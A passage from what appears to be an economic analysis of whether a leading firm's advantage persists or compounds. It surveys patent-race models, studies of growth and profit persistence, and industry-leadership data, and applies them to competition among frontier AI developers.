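The coefficients in these models are fixed, but companies decide how much to spend on research, and being ahead may change that decision. Economists have argued for decades about whether a lead makes a company spend more or less. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) surveys the debate.

Suppose a monopolist earns 100 a year from its current product, and a better product would raise that to 120. If an outsider introduced the better product instead, it would earn 60 and the monopolist would keep 30. A monopolist that faces no such threat gains only 20 by innovating, because the new product replaces profits it already has. The outsider has no existing profits to replace, so it would gain the full 60. Economists call this the replacement effect, and Kenneth Arrow used it in 1962 to argue that a secure monopolist has less reason to innovate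 than a competitive firm.

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982 that the threat of entry can reverse this. If the outsider will get the new product unless the monopolist gets it first, the monopolist earns 120 if it gets the product and 30 if it doesn't. It has 90 at stake and the outsider still has only 60, so it will outspend the outsider. Its stake is larger because one monopolist earns more than two competitors earn together.

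This result assumes that the company that spends most is certain to win, that a patent keeps everyone else out, and that the old product continues to compete with the new one. If the innovation made the old product worthless, the outsider would also earn 120, and both companies would have 120 at stake.

In Jennifer Reinganum's 1983 model, spending more on research makes an early discovery more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The monopolist keeps earning its 100 a year until somebody succeeds, and its own research would tend to end that income sooner. It therefore invests less than the challenger when the innovation makes the old product obsolete. Reinganum extended the model in 1985 to a series of innovations with many challengers, and the current leader again invests less than each of them. Even if a leader and three challengers had equal chances, a challenger would make the next breakthrough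 three times out of four.

Neither result is general. According to Gilbert, even when research is uncertain, a monopolist may invest more than twice as much as a challenger if the old technology is a close substitute for the new one. Salant's *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* (1982) showed that the monopolist's advantage disappears if companies can sell their patents, because the more efficient researcher then always wins the race. Etro's *Innovation by Leaders* found that a leader invests more than any outsider if entry is free and the leader can commit to a research budget before the others choose theirs.

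Reinganum's assumptions seem to fit the AI industry better than Gilbert and Newbery's. No patent stops a second developer from reaching the same capability, and developers can't be sure what their research will produce. Gilbert also concludes that competition favours innovation when rivalry over the old product is intense and the new product makes it obsolete. Both conditions are at least partly true of AI models. Still, the leading AI developer isn't a monopolist with comfortable profits to protect, so the replacement effect may be weak as well.

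### How a lead affects the next step

In some models of patent races, a company's past research does not make its next discovery more likely. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) point out in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that such a contest isn't really a race, because nobody can pull ahead. If experience accumulates and success is certain once a company has done enough research, even a tiny lead can be decisive. The follower gives up because it can see that the leader will finish first whatever the follower does. If discovery is uncertain or the follower can jump ahead, the follower has a reason to keep competing.

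Experience can also make a leader complacent. Gilbert describes a 2003 model by Ulrich Doraszelski in which a company's chance of success depends on both its current spending and its accumulated knowledge. A leader that has accumulated a lot of knowledge can cut its spending and still have a good chance of making the next discovery, so the follower may work harder and close the gap. If each addition to knowledge helps less than the one before, the follower always spends more than the leader. *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) cites some evidence for this from real companies, in studies from 1995, 1997 and 2004 where firms that were behind had a stronger incentive to innovate than firms defending a lead.

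Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, found that the gap between two competing firms tends to move towards whatever size gives them the highest joint payoff, meaning their combined profits minus the cost of their efforts.

Profits matter because they determine how much each firm would gain or lose if the gap closed. Suppose two firms earn 30 each when they are level, but the leader earns 90 and the follower 5 when there is a gap. The leader would lose 60 if the gap closed, while the follower would gain only 25, so the leader has more reason to defend the gap than the follower has to close it. The difference between their stakes, 35, is the amount by which their combined profits would fall, from 95 to 60. The monopolist in Gilbert and Newbery's model outspends the outsider for the same reason.

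Profits alone don't determine whether a lead grows, because the cost of effort can reverse the result. If a wide gap forces both firms to work hard, their joint payoff may be higher when the gap is narrower. Budd and colleagues also found cases in which the follower works harder than the leader even though every other influence favours the leader.

Aghion, Harris and colleagues (2001), in *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation*, added imitation to a model in which a follower must catch up before it can overtake. They found that rivals have the strongest incentive to innovate when they are level. If customers regard the two products as identical, level rivals compete their profits away to nothing, while a leader that is already far ahead gains little from another step. For example, if each step ahead cuts a firm's costs by 12%, the first step raises its profit from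 zero to 12% of the industry's sales, but the eleventh raises it only from 72% to 75%.

In this model, imitation repeatedly brings rivals level, and both then work hard to get ahead again. Either may become the new leader. A little imitation therefore usually speeds up the industry's progress, but too much slows it because a firm loses any advantage before it can profit from it. AI developers may likewise be competing so hard because even a short lead is profitable, so a close race with frequent changes of leader doesn't necessarily mean that a lead is worthless.

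Followers may also fall behind because of the projects they choose. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) models two firms with equal research budgets, each choosing between two approaches, one slightly more promising. If both choose the same approach, they succeed or fail together, and the gap doesn't change. The follower can catch up only by trying something different, so it picks the weaker approach more often than the leader does. Sometimes the gamble succeeds, but on average the leader moves further ahead. Cabral proved this for two firms, with approaches of nearly equal promise and, in the main result, a leader already far ahead. With several developers, any of the followers may be the one whose gamble succeeds.

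### Five conditions for a lasting lead

The models suggest five factors to look for in the evidence. Each makes a lead more durable, though a lead can sometimes last without all five.

1. *The lead raises the leader's own pace.* This is the positive part of b in the gap equation, and it includes b₁ in Sytsma's model when a better AI system directly speeds up research. A lead can also raise the leader's pace indirectly, through experience from deployment. Doraszelski's coasting leader is the opposite case, in which being ahead reduces effort.

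2. *Copying is slow.* Copying is the negative part of b and determines the size at which a lead settles. Doubling the rate of catch-up from 0.40 to 0.80 a year would cut the 28% lead in the first example to 13%. In the two-gap example with cross-effects of 0.3, the technology gap would have to close at more than 0.45 a year, rather than 0.3, to stop both gaps from growing.

3. *Customers find it costly to switch.* In Sytsma's model this would slow the closing of the deployment gap. Take the example in which both gaps close, with cross-effects of 0.2. If customers are reluctant to leave and the deployment gap closes at 0.1 a year instead of 0.2, the product of the catch-up rates falls from 0.06 to 0.03, below the 0.04 of the cross-effects, and the gaps widen. If customers switch as soon as a better model appears, a lead in technology brings only brief gains in revenue and experience.

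4. *Rivals cannot match the spending.* This corresponds to the link between income and hardware, μ. In the hardware example, halving μ to 0.025 turns widening gaps into closing ones. For companies, investors or a rich parent could have that effect by paying for a follower's chips, so the leader's higher revenue would no longer translate into a comparable advantage in compute.

5. *The technology does not change in kind.* The gap equation treats progress as continuous, with a leader's knowledge and equipment keeping their value. A new method can make much of that advantage worthless, as the obsolete product in Reinganum's model shows, and the leader may have had less reason to look for it. If a rival finds the new method first, the feedback that protected the old leader starts to work for the new one.

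A lead can hold at a fixed size under much weaker conditions than it needs to compound. A leader with a steady advantage in its rate of progress can stay ahead even if being ahead does nothing for its pace, as long as copying is slow enough to leave a noticeable gap. The lead compounds only if the combined feedback through research, customers and spending outweighs catch-up, and continues to do so as the gap grows. If a company has stayed in first place for years, that is evidence that its lead persists but not necessarily that it compounds, since a company whose lead had settled at 28% would also rank first.

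## Whether fast growth and high profits last in ordinary firms

The compounding argument holds only if the same developer stays faster for years. Economists have used decades of company accounts from other industries to test whether fast-growing companies keep growing fast and highly profitable ones stay that way. The results mean little unless compared with the persistence that luck alone would produce.

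### Gibrat's law

In 1931 the French engineer Robert Gibrat proposed that a company's percentage growth does not depend on its size. Under Gibrat's law, a company with $10 million in sales is as likely to grow by 20% next year as one with $10 billion. In the simplest version of the law, last year's growth also has no effect on this year's. Both a and b in the gap equation would then be zero, and the gap would change only by chance.

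Companies that follow this law still become very unequal, because percentage gains multiply. Suppose many companies start at the same size, and each one's growth varies at random from year to year with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. After 25 years, about one in six will be more than 2.7 times the typical size, and about one in 44 will be more than seven times. The largest companies will have grown faster than the others, but they are no more likely to grow fast in the 26th year.

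*The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates* (Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok, 2003) allows a rough check of Gibrat's law. It uses the accounts of companies listed on the main American stock exchanges from 1951 to 1998, about 2,900 a year on average. Over ten-year periods, the median company's sales grew by 10.2% a year, and the median large company's by 10.7%. For earnings, the figures were 9.7% and 9.3%. Typical growth was therefore almost the same for large companies as for the whole sample, as the law predicts.

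Sales growth rates varied less among large companies, though. The middle 80% of them increased sales by 2.5% to 16.3% a year, compared with 0.1% to 18.0% in the whole sample. These figures leave out companies that disappeared within the ten years, which probably makes small companies look better than they were.

Economists have since found other exceptions to the law. Small and young companies that survive tend to grow somewhat faster than large ones, and more erratically. The estimated correlation between a company's growth in one year and the next is usually weak, and it is positive in some studies and negative in others.

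### Runs of fast growth

Chan and colleagues tested whether fast growth lasts by counting the companies that beat the sample's median growth rate every year for up to ten years. With this method, one spectacular year can't make a company look consistently fast. If growth were pure luck, each company would have a 50% chance of beating the median in any one year, and 3.1% of companies would beat it five years in a row (0.5⁵).

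They applied it to sales, operating income before depreciation, and earnings (the profit left for shareholders before exceptional items). They also looked separately at technology companies, a group that included computer equipment, software, communications and pharmaceutical firms.

| Measure | All companies, 5 years | Technology, 5 years | All companies, 10 years | Technology, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
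| Sales | 6.3% | 8.5% | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Operating income | 3.6% | 5.3% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Earnings | 3.0% | 4.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Luck alone | 3.1% | 3.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Fast sales growth lasts longer than luck would explain. On average, 118 of the 1,878 companies that survived five years beat the median for sales growth every year, compared with the 59 expected from luck alone. A company that beat the median one year had about a 58% chance of doing so again the next, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.15. The chance was 59% after three fast years in a row and 63% after five. If only the previous year mattered, the chance would not rise with the length of the run, so some companies' sales probably grow faster for lasting reasons.

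Fast earnings growth shows almost no such persistence. A company whose earnings grew faster than the median had an even chance of doing so again the next year, and after five such years its chance was still only 52%. Chan and colleagues suggest that sales growth is easier to sustain because a company can cut prices, offer generous credit or open new stores, all of which may reduce its profit margins. AI developers' revenue could likewise keep growing rapidly for some years without matching growth in profits.

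The sales result also has limited relevance to a race between rivals, because it compares firms with each year's median across all industries. During a software boom, a mediocre software company could beat that median for years while losing ground to other software companies. AI developers all sell into the same fast-growing market, so the relevant measure is their growth relative to each other, which these counts don't provide.

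The figures for technology companies have the same weakness, but it doesn't explain all of their longer runs. In a single year, 51.6% of technology companies beat the median for sales. If each had a 51.6% chance every year, 3.7% would do it five years in a row, far below the actual 8.5%. For earnings, the same calculation gives 3.4% against an actual 4.1%, so chance could explain most of those runs. Five-year runs in earnings were also more common among technology companies that lasted at least ten years (5.2%) than among those that lasted five years but disappeared before the tenth (3.2%).

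Lasting differences in growth between companies could still exist despite the earnings result. Earnings contain temporary noise, and a temporary rise in one year makes the next year's growth look worse. If a company's earnings fluctuate at random around a steady trend, they grow faster than the trend two years running only when three successive results, measured relative to the trend, are in ascending order. Three random numbers have six possible orders, so the chance is one in six. Yet 24.9% of companies beat the median two years running, almost exactly the one in four that coin tossing would give. Either most changes in earnings are permanent, or lasting differences in growth raise the count by about as much as the noise lowers it.

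Chan and colleagues partly allowed for this by letting companies miss the median once or twice. In earnings, 9.9% of companies grew faster than the median in five years out of six, compared with the 9.4% expected by chance. In sales, 15.6% did. Even Microsoft would have failed a test that allowed no misses, because its earnings growth fell just short of the median in 1994.

### How quickly high profits fade

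A company can also keep an advantage without growing unusually fast, by staying more profitable than others. The usual measure is return on assets, which is a year's profit divided by the value of the company's assets. The economist Dennis Mueller developed the standard method for studying its persistence in work published in 1977 and 1986. It predicts each year's profit rate from the previous one:

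profit rate this year = c + λ × profit rate last year + chance

In practice, λ lies between 0, at which high profits would vanish within a year, and 1, at which they would not erode at all. Profits settle at c/(1 − λ), where c is a constant. For example, if λ is 0.62 and a company has a lasting advantage worth 1.9 points a year, its profit rate settles 5 points above normal. Mueller estimated a separate level for each company, so the method allows some companies to stay above average permanently. The profit equation is the same as the gap equation, but in yearly steps and with profit in place of capability.

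Fama and French (2000), in *Forecasting Profitability and Earnings*, estimated how fast profits return to the average, using American data from 1964 to 1996. In their simplest model, 38% of the gap closes each year, so λ is 0.62. A company 10 points above normal is on average 6.2 points above it after one year, 3.8 after two and 2.4 after three. Half of the excess is gone in about a year and a half.

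A single rate is only an approximation. Fama and French found that profits reverted faster when they were below average, and also when they were far from average in either direction. Moderately high profits therefore probably fade more slowly than 38% a year. Exceptionally high profits fade faster than moderately high ones, which is evidence against the idea that a very large lead protects itself.

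High profits do not seem to fade faster in technology-intensive industries. Vaaler and McNamara (2010), in *Are Technology-Intensive Industries More Dynamically Competitive?*, applied a version of Mueller's method to American businesses from 1978 to 1997. They classed 31 industries as technology-intensive because they spent an unusually large share of sales on research and development. Unusually high or low profits moved back towards the average by about 29% a year in these industries and 34% elsewhere, giving half-lives of 2.0 and 1.7 years. Vaaler and McNamara treat the difference cautiously because allowing for it barely improves the model's predictions of profits.

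An average over thousands of companies might hide a few that stay exceptional for decades. Wiggins and Ruefli (2002), in *Sustained Competitive Advantage*, looked for such companies among 6,772 in 40 industries over 25 years. They used a statistical test to divide companies into superior, ordinary and inferior performers, then examined how long the superior ones stayed superior. Only a very small minority achieved superior performance, and it very rarely lasted long.

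The size of this minority depends on the measure. In a later study by the same two researchers, as reported by Vaaler and McNamara, companies with at least ten consecutive superior years made up about 8% of observations by return on assets, but only about 4% by Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the cost of replacing its assets.

### Whether advantages have become shorter

In the 1990s the management scholar Richard D'Aveni and others argued that competition had accelerated so much that companies could hold only temporary advantages. They called this hypercompetition. If they were right, data from earlier decades would overstate how long a lead lasts today.

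*Schumpeter's ghost* (Wiggins and Ruefli, 2005) found that companies had more difficulty sustaining an advantage as time went on, in a broad range of industries and not only in high technology. Companies that stayed ahead for a long time increasingly did so through a series of short advantages instead of a single long one. An AI developer that repeatedly regains first place with new models would fit this pattern better than one that never loses it.

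*Same as It Ever Was* (McNamara, Vaaler and Devers, 2003) found little evidence that business performance was becoming steadily less stable. The study covered nearly 20,000 businesses in more than 900 industries between 1978 and 1997. Performance became less stable until the late 1980s and then more stable again. This suggests a cycle, and a researcher who looked only at the first half would have seen a steady decline in stability.

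Vaaler and McNamara's later study examined technology-intensive industries, where hypercompetition seemed most likely. Across all 2,309 businesses in those industries, high and low profits lasted about as long at the end of the period as at the beginning. Businesses with above-average profits even became somewhat more likely to stay above average.

The exception was businesses whose profits were more than two standard deviations above their industry's average (about the top 2%). Their estimated chance of staying there for another year fell from 73.5% in 1978 to 31.4% by the end of the period. The time trend in the model alone would have lowered it only to about 42%, and the rest of the fall appears to come from changes in economic growth and inflation. The estimate rests on 218 observations. With a cut-off of three standard deviations, there were only 50 observations and the trend was no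 longer statistically significant.

The comparison with other industries draws on more data. A technology-intensive business more than three standard deviations above average had a 55% chance of staying there for another year, compared with 74% for a business in another industry. For businesses more than two standard deviations above average, the chances were 60% and 67%, a difference that could more easily be due to luck. Technology businesses therefore seem to keep ordinary advantages about as well as other businesses do but to lose extreme ones sooner, and the extreme cases matter most for an argument about leaders.

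All of these data end in 1997. In one study with later data, Lindskov, Sund and Dreyer (2021) repeated much of the McNamara analysis on 266 Danish companies in seven industries from 1980 to 2017. High and low profits faded at a stable rate over that period, although companies became slightly less likely to survive. The sample is small, and the result may not apply to the largest American technology companies.

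*Entering a Golden Age of Sustained Superiority* (2020) uses data from 1966 to 2015 to examine when American listed companies begin long spells of exceptional performance. These spells tend to begin around two points, the first being when companies go public. The paper distinguishes opportunities that a company discovers, which are often quick to exploit but easy to copy, from those it creates through cumulative work, which take longer but are harder to copy. Neither study covers the years in which companies have competed over large language models.

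### Why the estimates range from two years to eighteen

Using 30 years of data on more than 4,000 American companies, Wibbens (2019) estimated in *Performance persistence in the presence of higher‐order resources* that a competitive advantage lasts about 18 years on average. Earlier work had suggested about five, according to *Why some companies are more profitable for years longer than their competitors* (2018), an article from INSEAD, the business school where Wibbens teaches. If advantages fade at a constant rate, an average of 18 years corresponds to a half-life of about 12.5 years, roughly eight times Fama and French's figure.

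The difference comes from what sustains profits in each model. Brands, patents and specialised plants raise profits directly, but rivals gradually erode their value. Wibbens adds higher-order resources, such as good strategic planning, skill in buying other companies and superior forecasts. These help a company replace each advantage as it wears out, but do not raise profits directly. In AI, a research group that reliably produces the next good method would be a higher-order resource, while the current AI model would be an ordinary one.

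Temporary luck can also make profits appear to fade much faster than they do. Suppose 65% of the variance in profit rates between companies comes from lasting advantages that fade by 5% a year, and the other 35% comes from luck that lasts one year. On average, a company 10 points above normal then gets 6.5 of those points from lasting advantages and 3.5 from luck. A year later the luck is gone and the company is 6.2 points above normal, as in Fama and French's simple model. After that, the two predictions differ, because the remaining advantage in this example fades by only 5% a year.

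| Years later | Excess profit if 38% fades every year | Excess profit with lasting advantage and one-year luck |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 3.9 |

A regression that compares each year only with the one before cannot distinguish these two cases. The half-life of a year and a half comes from assuming that the first year's decline repeats indefinitely. Wibbens's dissertation, *Exploring The Multi-Trillion Dollar Question*, shows that higher-order resources cause a related problem. They make each year's profit depend on the previous two years, so whether profits have been rising or falling helps predict the next year's.

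That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the runs that Chan and colleagues counted. If growth in profits persists, as Wibbens's model implies, more companies should have long runs of fast earnings growth than luck would produce. The two findings are compatible if temporary noise hides the persistence, but then the 18-year figure depends on the model separating noise from lasting advantage correctly. That figure is also an average inferred from a model, and 30 years of data contain few complete 18-year advantages. The true figure for a typical company probably lies between the two estimates, but these studies don't narrow it much further.

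Researchers disagree over whether advantages have become shorter because they studied different groups of companies. McNamara and colleagues measured how profits fade across all businesses, including bad and mediocre ones, while Wiggins and Ruefli concentrated on the best. Vaaler and McNamara object that innovation affects companies at every level of performance, so a test should include them all. That is reasonable for a study of competition in general, but Wiggins and Ruefli's group is more relevant to whether leaders keep their leads. Vaaler and McNamara's own result for the top 2% is also in the same direction as Wiggins and Ruefli's.

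### Long leads produced by luck

*Random Walks and Sustained Competitive Advantage* (Denrell, 2004) showed that a company may stay ahead for many years without having anything its rivals lack. Suppose two identical companies start level, and each year a coin toss decides which of them gains a step on the other. The gap between them is then a random walk, meaning that it changes by random steps with nothing pulling it back towards zero.

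In a long contest of this kind, there is about a 41% chance that one company will be ahead at least 90% of the time, although most people would expect the lead to change hands regularly. In about half of such contests, the company that leads at the midpoint stays ahead until the end. Once luck has produced a gap, the other company needs equally good luck to close it, which can take a very long time.

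Denrell applied this to a model in which competing companies choose how much to produce and their costs follow random walks. Although no company had an initial advantage, their profits could be substantially persistent. He concluded that lasting profits are not necessarily strong evidence of a systematic difference between companies. He added that they may still persuade people, because most of us don't expect chance to produce long leads.

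Gibrat's law is consistent with Denrell's result. If growth is unpredictable, company sizes follow something close to a random walk, and the same company may be the largest for decades without being more likely than its rivals to grow fast next year. The length of a lead is therefore a poor test of the compounding argument. A better test is whether companies that are already ahead keep gaining more often than expected by chance. In Chan and colleagues' data, companies with fast past growth did so modestly more often than chance for sales, but not for earnings, though the comparison is with all companies rather than direct rivals.

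Profit rates tend to return towards the average, so a pure random walk overstates how long chance alone would keep a company's profits high. Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed (2012), in *How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?*, built a stricter benchmark from American companies between 1965 and 2008. They ranked companies by percentile each year and assumed that a company's chance of moving to any other percentile depended only on its current one, not on its earlier history. If a company stays near the top for longer than this process can plausibly explain, something other than chance is probably keeping it there.

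Luck alone can keep some companies at the top for years. If 500 companies are in the top tenth and each has a 60% chance of staying there every year, about five will stay there for ten years in a row without being better than the rest. Henderson and colleagues found more long-lasting top performers than their chance benchmark predicted, so luck does not explain all of them. But a company chosen because it is already famous could easily be a lucky one. *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* argues that researchers should take random variation seriously as an explanation, since it accounts for several regularities that others attribute to management.

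### From profits to technical leads

None of these studies measured technology, and a company's profits can move differently from its technical position. If two companies cut their prices to win customers, the one with the better product may lose most of its profit but keep its full technical lead. A company whose customers find it hard to switch may remain profitable after a rival has overtaken it. Companies also usually record research spending as an immediate cost, so a developer that spends heavily on its next model can look less successful than one that has stopped trying to improve.

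The 38% reversion rate reflects the combined effects of copying, price cuts, new entrants, changes in demand and luck, so it is not an estimate of how quickly an AI developer's rivals close a gap in capability. A technical lead might erode faster or more slowly.

Annual accounts are also too infrequent to track the AI race as it stood in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI traded first place more than once within a financial year. They might show an advantage that lasted through several generations of models, but not a four-month lead. Records of which firm ranked first in an industry are somewhat more relevant, because they compare direct rivals.

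The averages may also understate what happens in markets where small advantages grow. Wibbens (2021), in *The Role of Competitive Amplification in Explaining Sustained Performance Heterogeneity*, models when that should occur. Differences grow most when companies compete with resources that have some of these properties:

- a company can use them at any scale without using them up;
- they require large investments that it can't recover;
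- they lose value quickly;
- building them in a hurry costs much more than building them slowly.

The company that is ahead then has more reason to invest than the follower, and the market may even end in a monopoly.

Frontier AI models have at least the first three properties. A developer can serve millions of users with one model, cannot recover the cost of training it, and has to replace it within months. On this account, AI leads could last longer than an average across retailers, utilities and manufacturers suggests. But the theory concerns how much a company gains from investing, and a follower with patient investors may keep spending even when the leader has more to gain. Because models lose their value quickly, that follower also gets a new chance to overtake the leader every few months.

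## How long firms stay first in their industries

Scholars have long disagreed about how often to expect an industry's leading firm to change. The business historian Alfred Chandler argued in 1990 that companies which invested early and on a large scale often stayed on top for decades, because they built capabilities that latecomers struggled to match. In the 1940s, the economist Joseph Schumpeter described capitalism as a process of "creative destruction", in which new firms with better products displace established ones.

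Creative destruction seems to account for only a small part of economic growth. Chicago Booth Review's *Why 'Creative Disruption' Is Overblown* reports estimates by the economists Hsieh and Klenow that it accounted for 19% of American growth from 1976 to 1986 and 13% from 2003 to 2013. According to *How Destructive is Innovation?*, improvements that established companies make to their own products appear to contribute more. An industry can therefore change quickly while the same company stays first.

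*The persistence of market leadership* (Kato and Honjo, 2009) found that the firms leading Japanese manufacturing industries in 1975 kept first place for another 20 years on average. Leads tended to last in capital-intensive industries and in those where the law allowed cartels. ARF's *key elements of long term market leadership* summarises a study of leading brands in 125 product categories between 1921 and 2010. Half of the brands lost first place within 12 to 52 years, depending on the era and the type of product, and those that did very rarely got it back.

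A 20-year lead could seem long to followers of Chandler and short to followers of Schumpeter. Sutton (2007), in *Market Share Dynamics and the "Persistence of Leadership" Debate*, tried to settle the disagreement by calculating how long leads would last by chance.

### Sutton's benchmark

In Sutton's benchmark, market shares move at random, and only the present shares affect what comes next. A gap that a follower has just narrowed therefore has no tendency to narrow further or widen again. Real leads that last longer than this benchmark predicts would favour Chandler, and shorter ones would favour Schumpeter.

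The data cover 45 narrowly defined Japanese industries, such as beer, margarine and cash registers, over about 23 years from the mid-1970s. In the 2004 working version of the paper, Sutton says he chose Japan partly because mergers there were rare. Only one merger in the data involved leading firms, so hardly any changes in first place came from mergers.

To calculate the benchmark, Sutton needed to know how much a company's market share typically changes in a year. He found that the variance of the yearly change rises in proportion to the share, so the standard deviation rises in proportion to the square root of the share. A firm with 40% of a market therefore has yearly swings twice as large, in percentage points, as a firm with 10%, but half as large relative to its own size. This pattern would be expected if large firms have more products and the sales of each product vary independently.

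The square root of a firm's share therefore varies by about the same amount each year whether the firm is large or small. In most of the industries, changes in the top two firms' shares were also practically unrelated to each other. Sutton could then measure the distance between them as

gap = (√leader's share − √follower's share) / (σ√2)

where σ is the typical yearly change in the square root of a share in that industry. Each year this gap moves at random by about one unit.

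Suppose the leader has 36% of the market, the follower has 25%, and σ is 0.25. The leader's share then typically moves by 3 points a year and the follower's by 2.5. The square roots of the shares are 6 and 5, and the gap between them is about 2.8 times its typical yearly change. Over 15 years, a random walk typically moves almost 4 times its typical yearly change, and the follower has a little under a 40% chance of overtaking at some point. An 11-point lead would therefore usually last 15 years even if neither firm were better than the other.

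In the first of two tests, Sutton took the years after an industry's top two firms changed places and divided them into two equal halves. By chance alone, the firms should change places again during the second half in 50% of industries, however volatile the industry is. In 18 industries, the firms had changed places early enough for this test, so chance predicted another change in the second half in nine of them, but it happened in only five. Chance would produce five or fewer 4.8% of the time, so the result is suggestive, but it rests on few industries.

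The second test used all 45 industries and counted how many leaders fell behind their nearest rival. The table shows the results from the fifth year of the data onwards.

| Years after the start | Leaders overtaken | Expected by chance | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.6 | 0.2–6.0 |
| 5 | 9 | 8.2 | 3.7–11.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 12.1 | 7.1–16.4 |
| 15 | 11 | 14.7 | 9.4–18.9 |

After 15 years, 34 of the 45 leaders were still ahead of the firm that had been second. The benchmark predicted about 30, so chance explains most of this apparent stability. Sutton repeated the test from four starting dates, and for two of them the number of overtakings fell outside the 95% range.

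The shortfall in the table comes entirely from the later years. Nine followers overtook the leader in the first five years, slightly more than expected, but only two more did in the next ten, against a benchmark of between six and seven. Perhaps leaders that stayed ahead for the first few years were better than their rivals. But there was no reason to pick a five-year cut-off before seeing the numbers, so the pattern could easily be due to chance.

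Sutton's paper concludes only that at least some industries keep their leaders longer than the benchmark predicts. Even in those industries, the lead need not be compounding. In the version of Chandler's view that Sutton describes, a firm has a stable advantage in capability, and the gap returns to its usual size after a bad year. In the gap equation, this is a settled lead, with a positive *a* and a negative *b*. Sutton also found no significant link between changes in the gap in one year and in later years, so a leader that had just gained ground was no more likely than usual to gain again.

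### Margarine, beer and cash registers

The averages combine industries with very different histories. Japanese cash registers went from electromechanical machines to electronic ones and then to networks of computers, and market shares swung wildly as one firm after another gained a technical advantage. Pocket calculators also changed quickly, but the top two firms both innovated more and took market share from everyone else. Fast technical change can evidently either weaken the leaders' position or strengthen it.

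Margarine makers constantly introduced new varieties, yet their market shares hardly changed because rivals immediately copied whatever sold well. Fast copying normally erodes a technological lead, but here it protected the sales ranking, since no challenger could keep a better product to itself long enough to win customers. Similarly, if AI developers match each other's models within weeks, first place in capability could change often while the largest seller stays the same.

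In the beer industry, one firm moved up the ranking when its rivals were slow to copy its product. In the late 1970s brewers competed with novel bottles and cans, and market shares stayed stable. In the 1980s Asahi, then the fourth-largest brewer, launched a dry beer. Rivals were slow to respond, and Asahi rose to second place. Kirin, the market leader, eventually launched its own dry beer, but it sold less than Asahi's over the following decade. Sutton doubts that any measurable feature of the industry could have predicted that rivals would answer one campaign and ignore the other. He suspects that their responses depended on how likely they thought each campaign was to succeed.

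In the photocopier industry, the firm that ranked third in 1974 gradually caught up with the leader through better technology, and the two then shared first place for 15 years. Such shifts are a reason to be cautious about any industry as young as frontier AI.

### The fall in turnover since 2000

Leading American firms appear to have become harder to displace. *Declining Industrial Dynamism* (Bessen, Denk and colleagues, 2020) estimates how often companies drop out of the top four in their industry by sales. The rate rose for several decades from 1970, then fell sharply after 2000. In *How Big Companies Use Technology To Stifle Competition*, Bessen puts the chance of dropping out within four years at over 20% before the fall and around 10% after it.

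Spread evenly over the four years, those figures correspond to a yearly chance of leaving the top four of about 5.4% before and 2.6% after. If the rates stayed constant, an average firm would remain in the top four for about 18 years at the old rate and 38 at the new one. These figures measure how long firms stay in the top four rather than how long they stay first.

Bessen and colleagues link the fall to software that large firms develop for their own use. Walmart's systems, for example, let it stock far more products than its rivals and restock them faster. American companies spent $19 billion on such software in 1985 and now spend over $240 billion a year. The top four firms in each industry have increased their spending eightfold since 2000, far more than the firms just below them.

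*Declining Industrial Disruption*, a summary by Bessen and colleagues, compares top firms with second-tier ones on acquisitions, economies of scale, research spending and lobbying. None of those gaps changed when displacement of top firms began to fall, but the gap in software spending widened greatly. Michel, who reviewed the full paper for the innovation organisation SSTI, adds that acquisitions by top-four firms peaked in the mid-1990s and then held steady at about 0.6 a year. Bessen and colleagues conclude that spending on software and similar assets can account for most of the decline in displacement, and that the link appears to be causal.

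Victor Bennett, a management scholar, found that companies in the top ranks had become increasingly likely to stay there since the 1970s. If he is right, the trend began well before the software boom of 2000, and software can explain only part of it. Sutton's benchmark suggests that some of the fall in turnover may also just reflect wider gaps between the largest firms and the rest. When those gaps widen, whatever the cause, random changes in market share are less likely to push a firm out of the top four.

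### Why leaders became harder to displace

The economists Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates blame slower diffusion of knowledge from leaders to followers. Economic Innovation Group's *Trends in U.S. Business Dynamism and the Innovation Landscape* (2023) explains that followers that learn less from the leader fall further behind and see less point in trying to catch up. The leader then faces less pressure and also makes less effort. In the gap equation, catch-up has weakened, so the gap settles at a larger size.

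*Unlocking Frontier Technology* (Bessen, 2021) gives examples of how the spread of technology between firms has slowed. General Motors introduced the automatic transmission in 1940, and by the early 1950s every major American carmaker offered one, partly because General Motors licensed it to rivals. Walmart lacks a similar incentive to license its logistics software to Sears, because the software distinguishes it from its rivals. Systems like Walmart's are also too complex to copy easily, and skilled workers change employers less often than they used to.

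The direct evidence for slower diffusion is mixed. *Market Concentration and the Productivity Slowdown* (Olmstead-Rumsey, 2022) points out that Akcigit and Ates infer it from falling rates of business entry, which could have many other causes. *Mega Firms and New Technological Trajectories in the U.S.* (Braguinsky, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found that since 2001, knowledge from the largest firms' most novel patents has spread more widely relative to knowledge from other firms' patents. This doesn't refute Bessen, because patents are public, unlike Walmart's internal software. *No, Market Leaders Are Not Driving Declines in Innovation and Economic Dynamism* (ITIF, 2024) disputes the model's assumptions and argues that a widening productivity gap can be beneficial.

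Olmstead-Rumsey's own explanation is that followers' innovations have become smaller. She measured each new patent's value by how the owner's share price reacted to its approval, then compared that value with the value of the patents the firm already had. The data cover 1.3 million patents from 1980 to 2017. By this measure, followers' innovations were larger than leaders' on average. Followers' innovations grew during the 1990s and shrank sharply after 2000, most of all in high technology.

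In her model, followers that can no longer expect a big jump cut their research, and leaders slightly increase theirs. This change alone explains the whole rise in concentration between the 1990s and the 2000s. The average leader's share of its industry's sales rose from around 40% in the 1990s to over 50% by 2017. Leaders' growing spending on software seems to fit this explanation better than the idea that they reduced their effort, although software for internal use is only one kind of effort.

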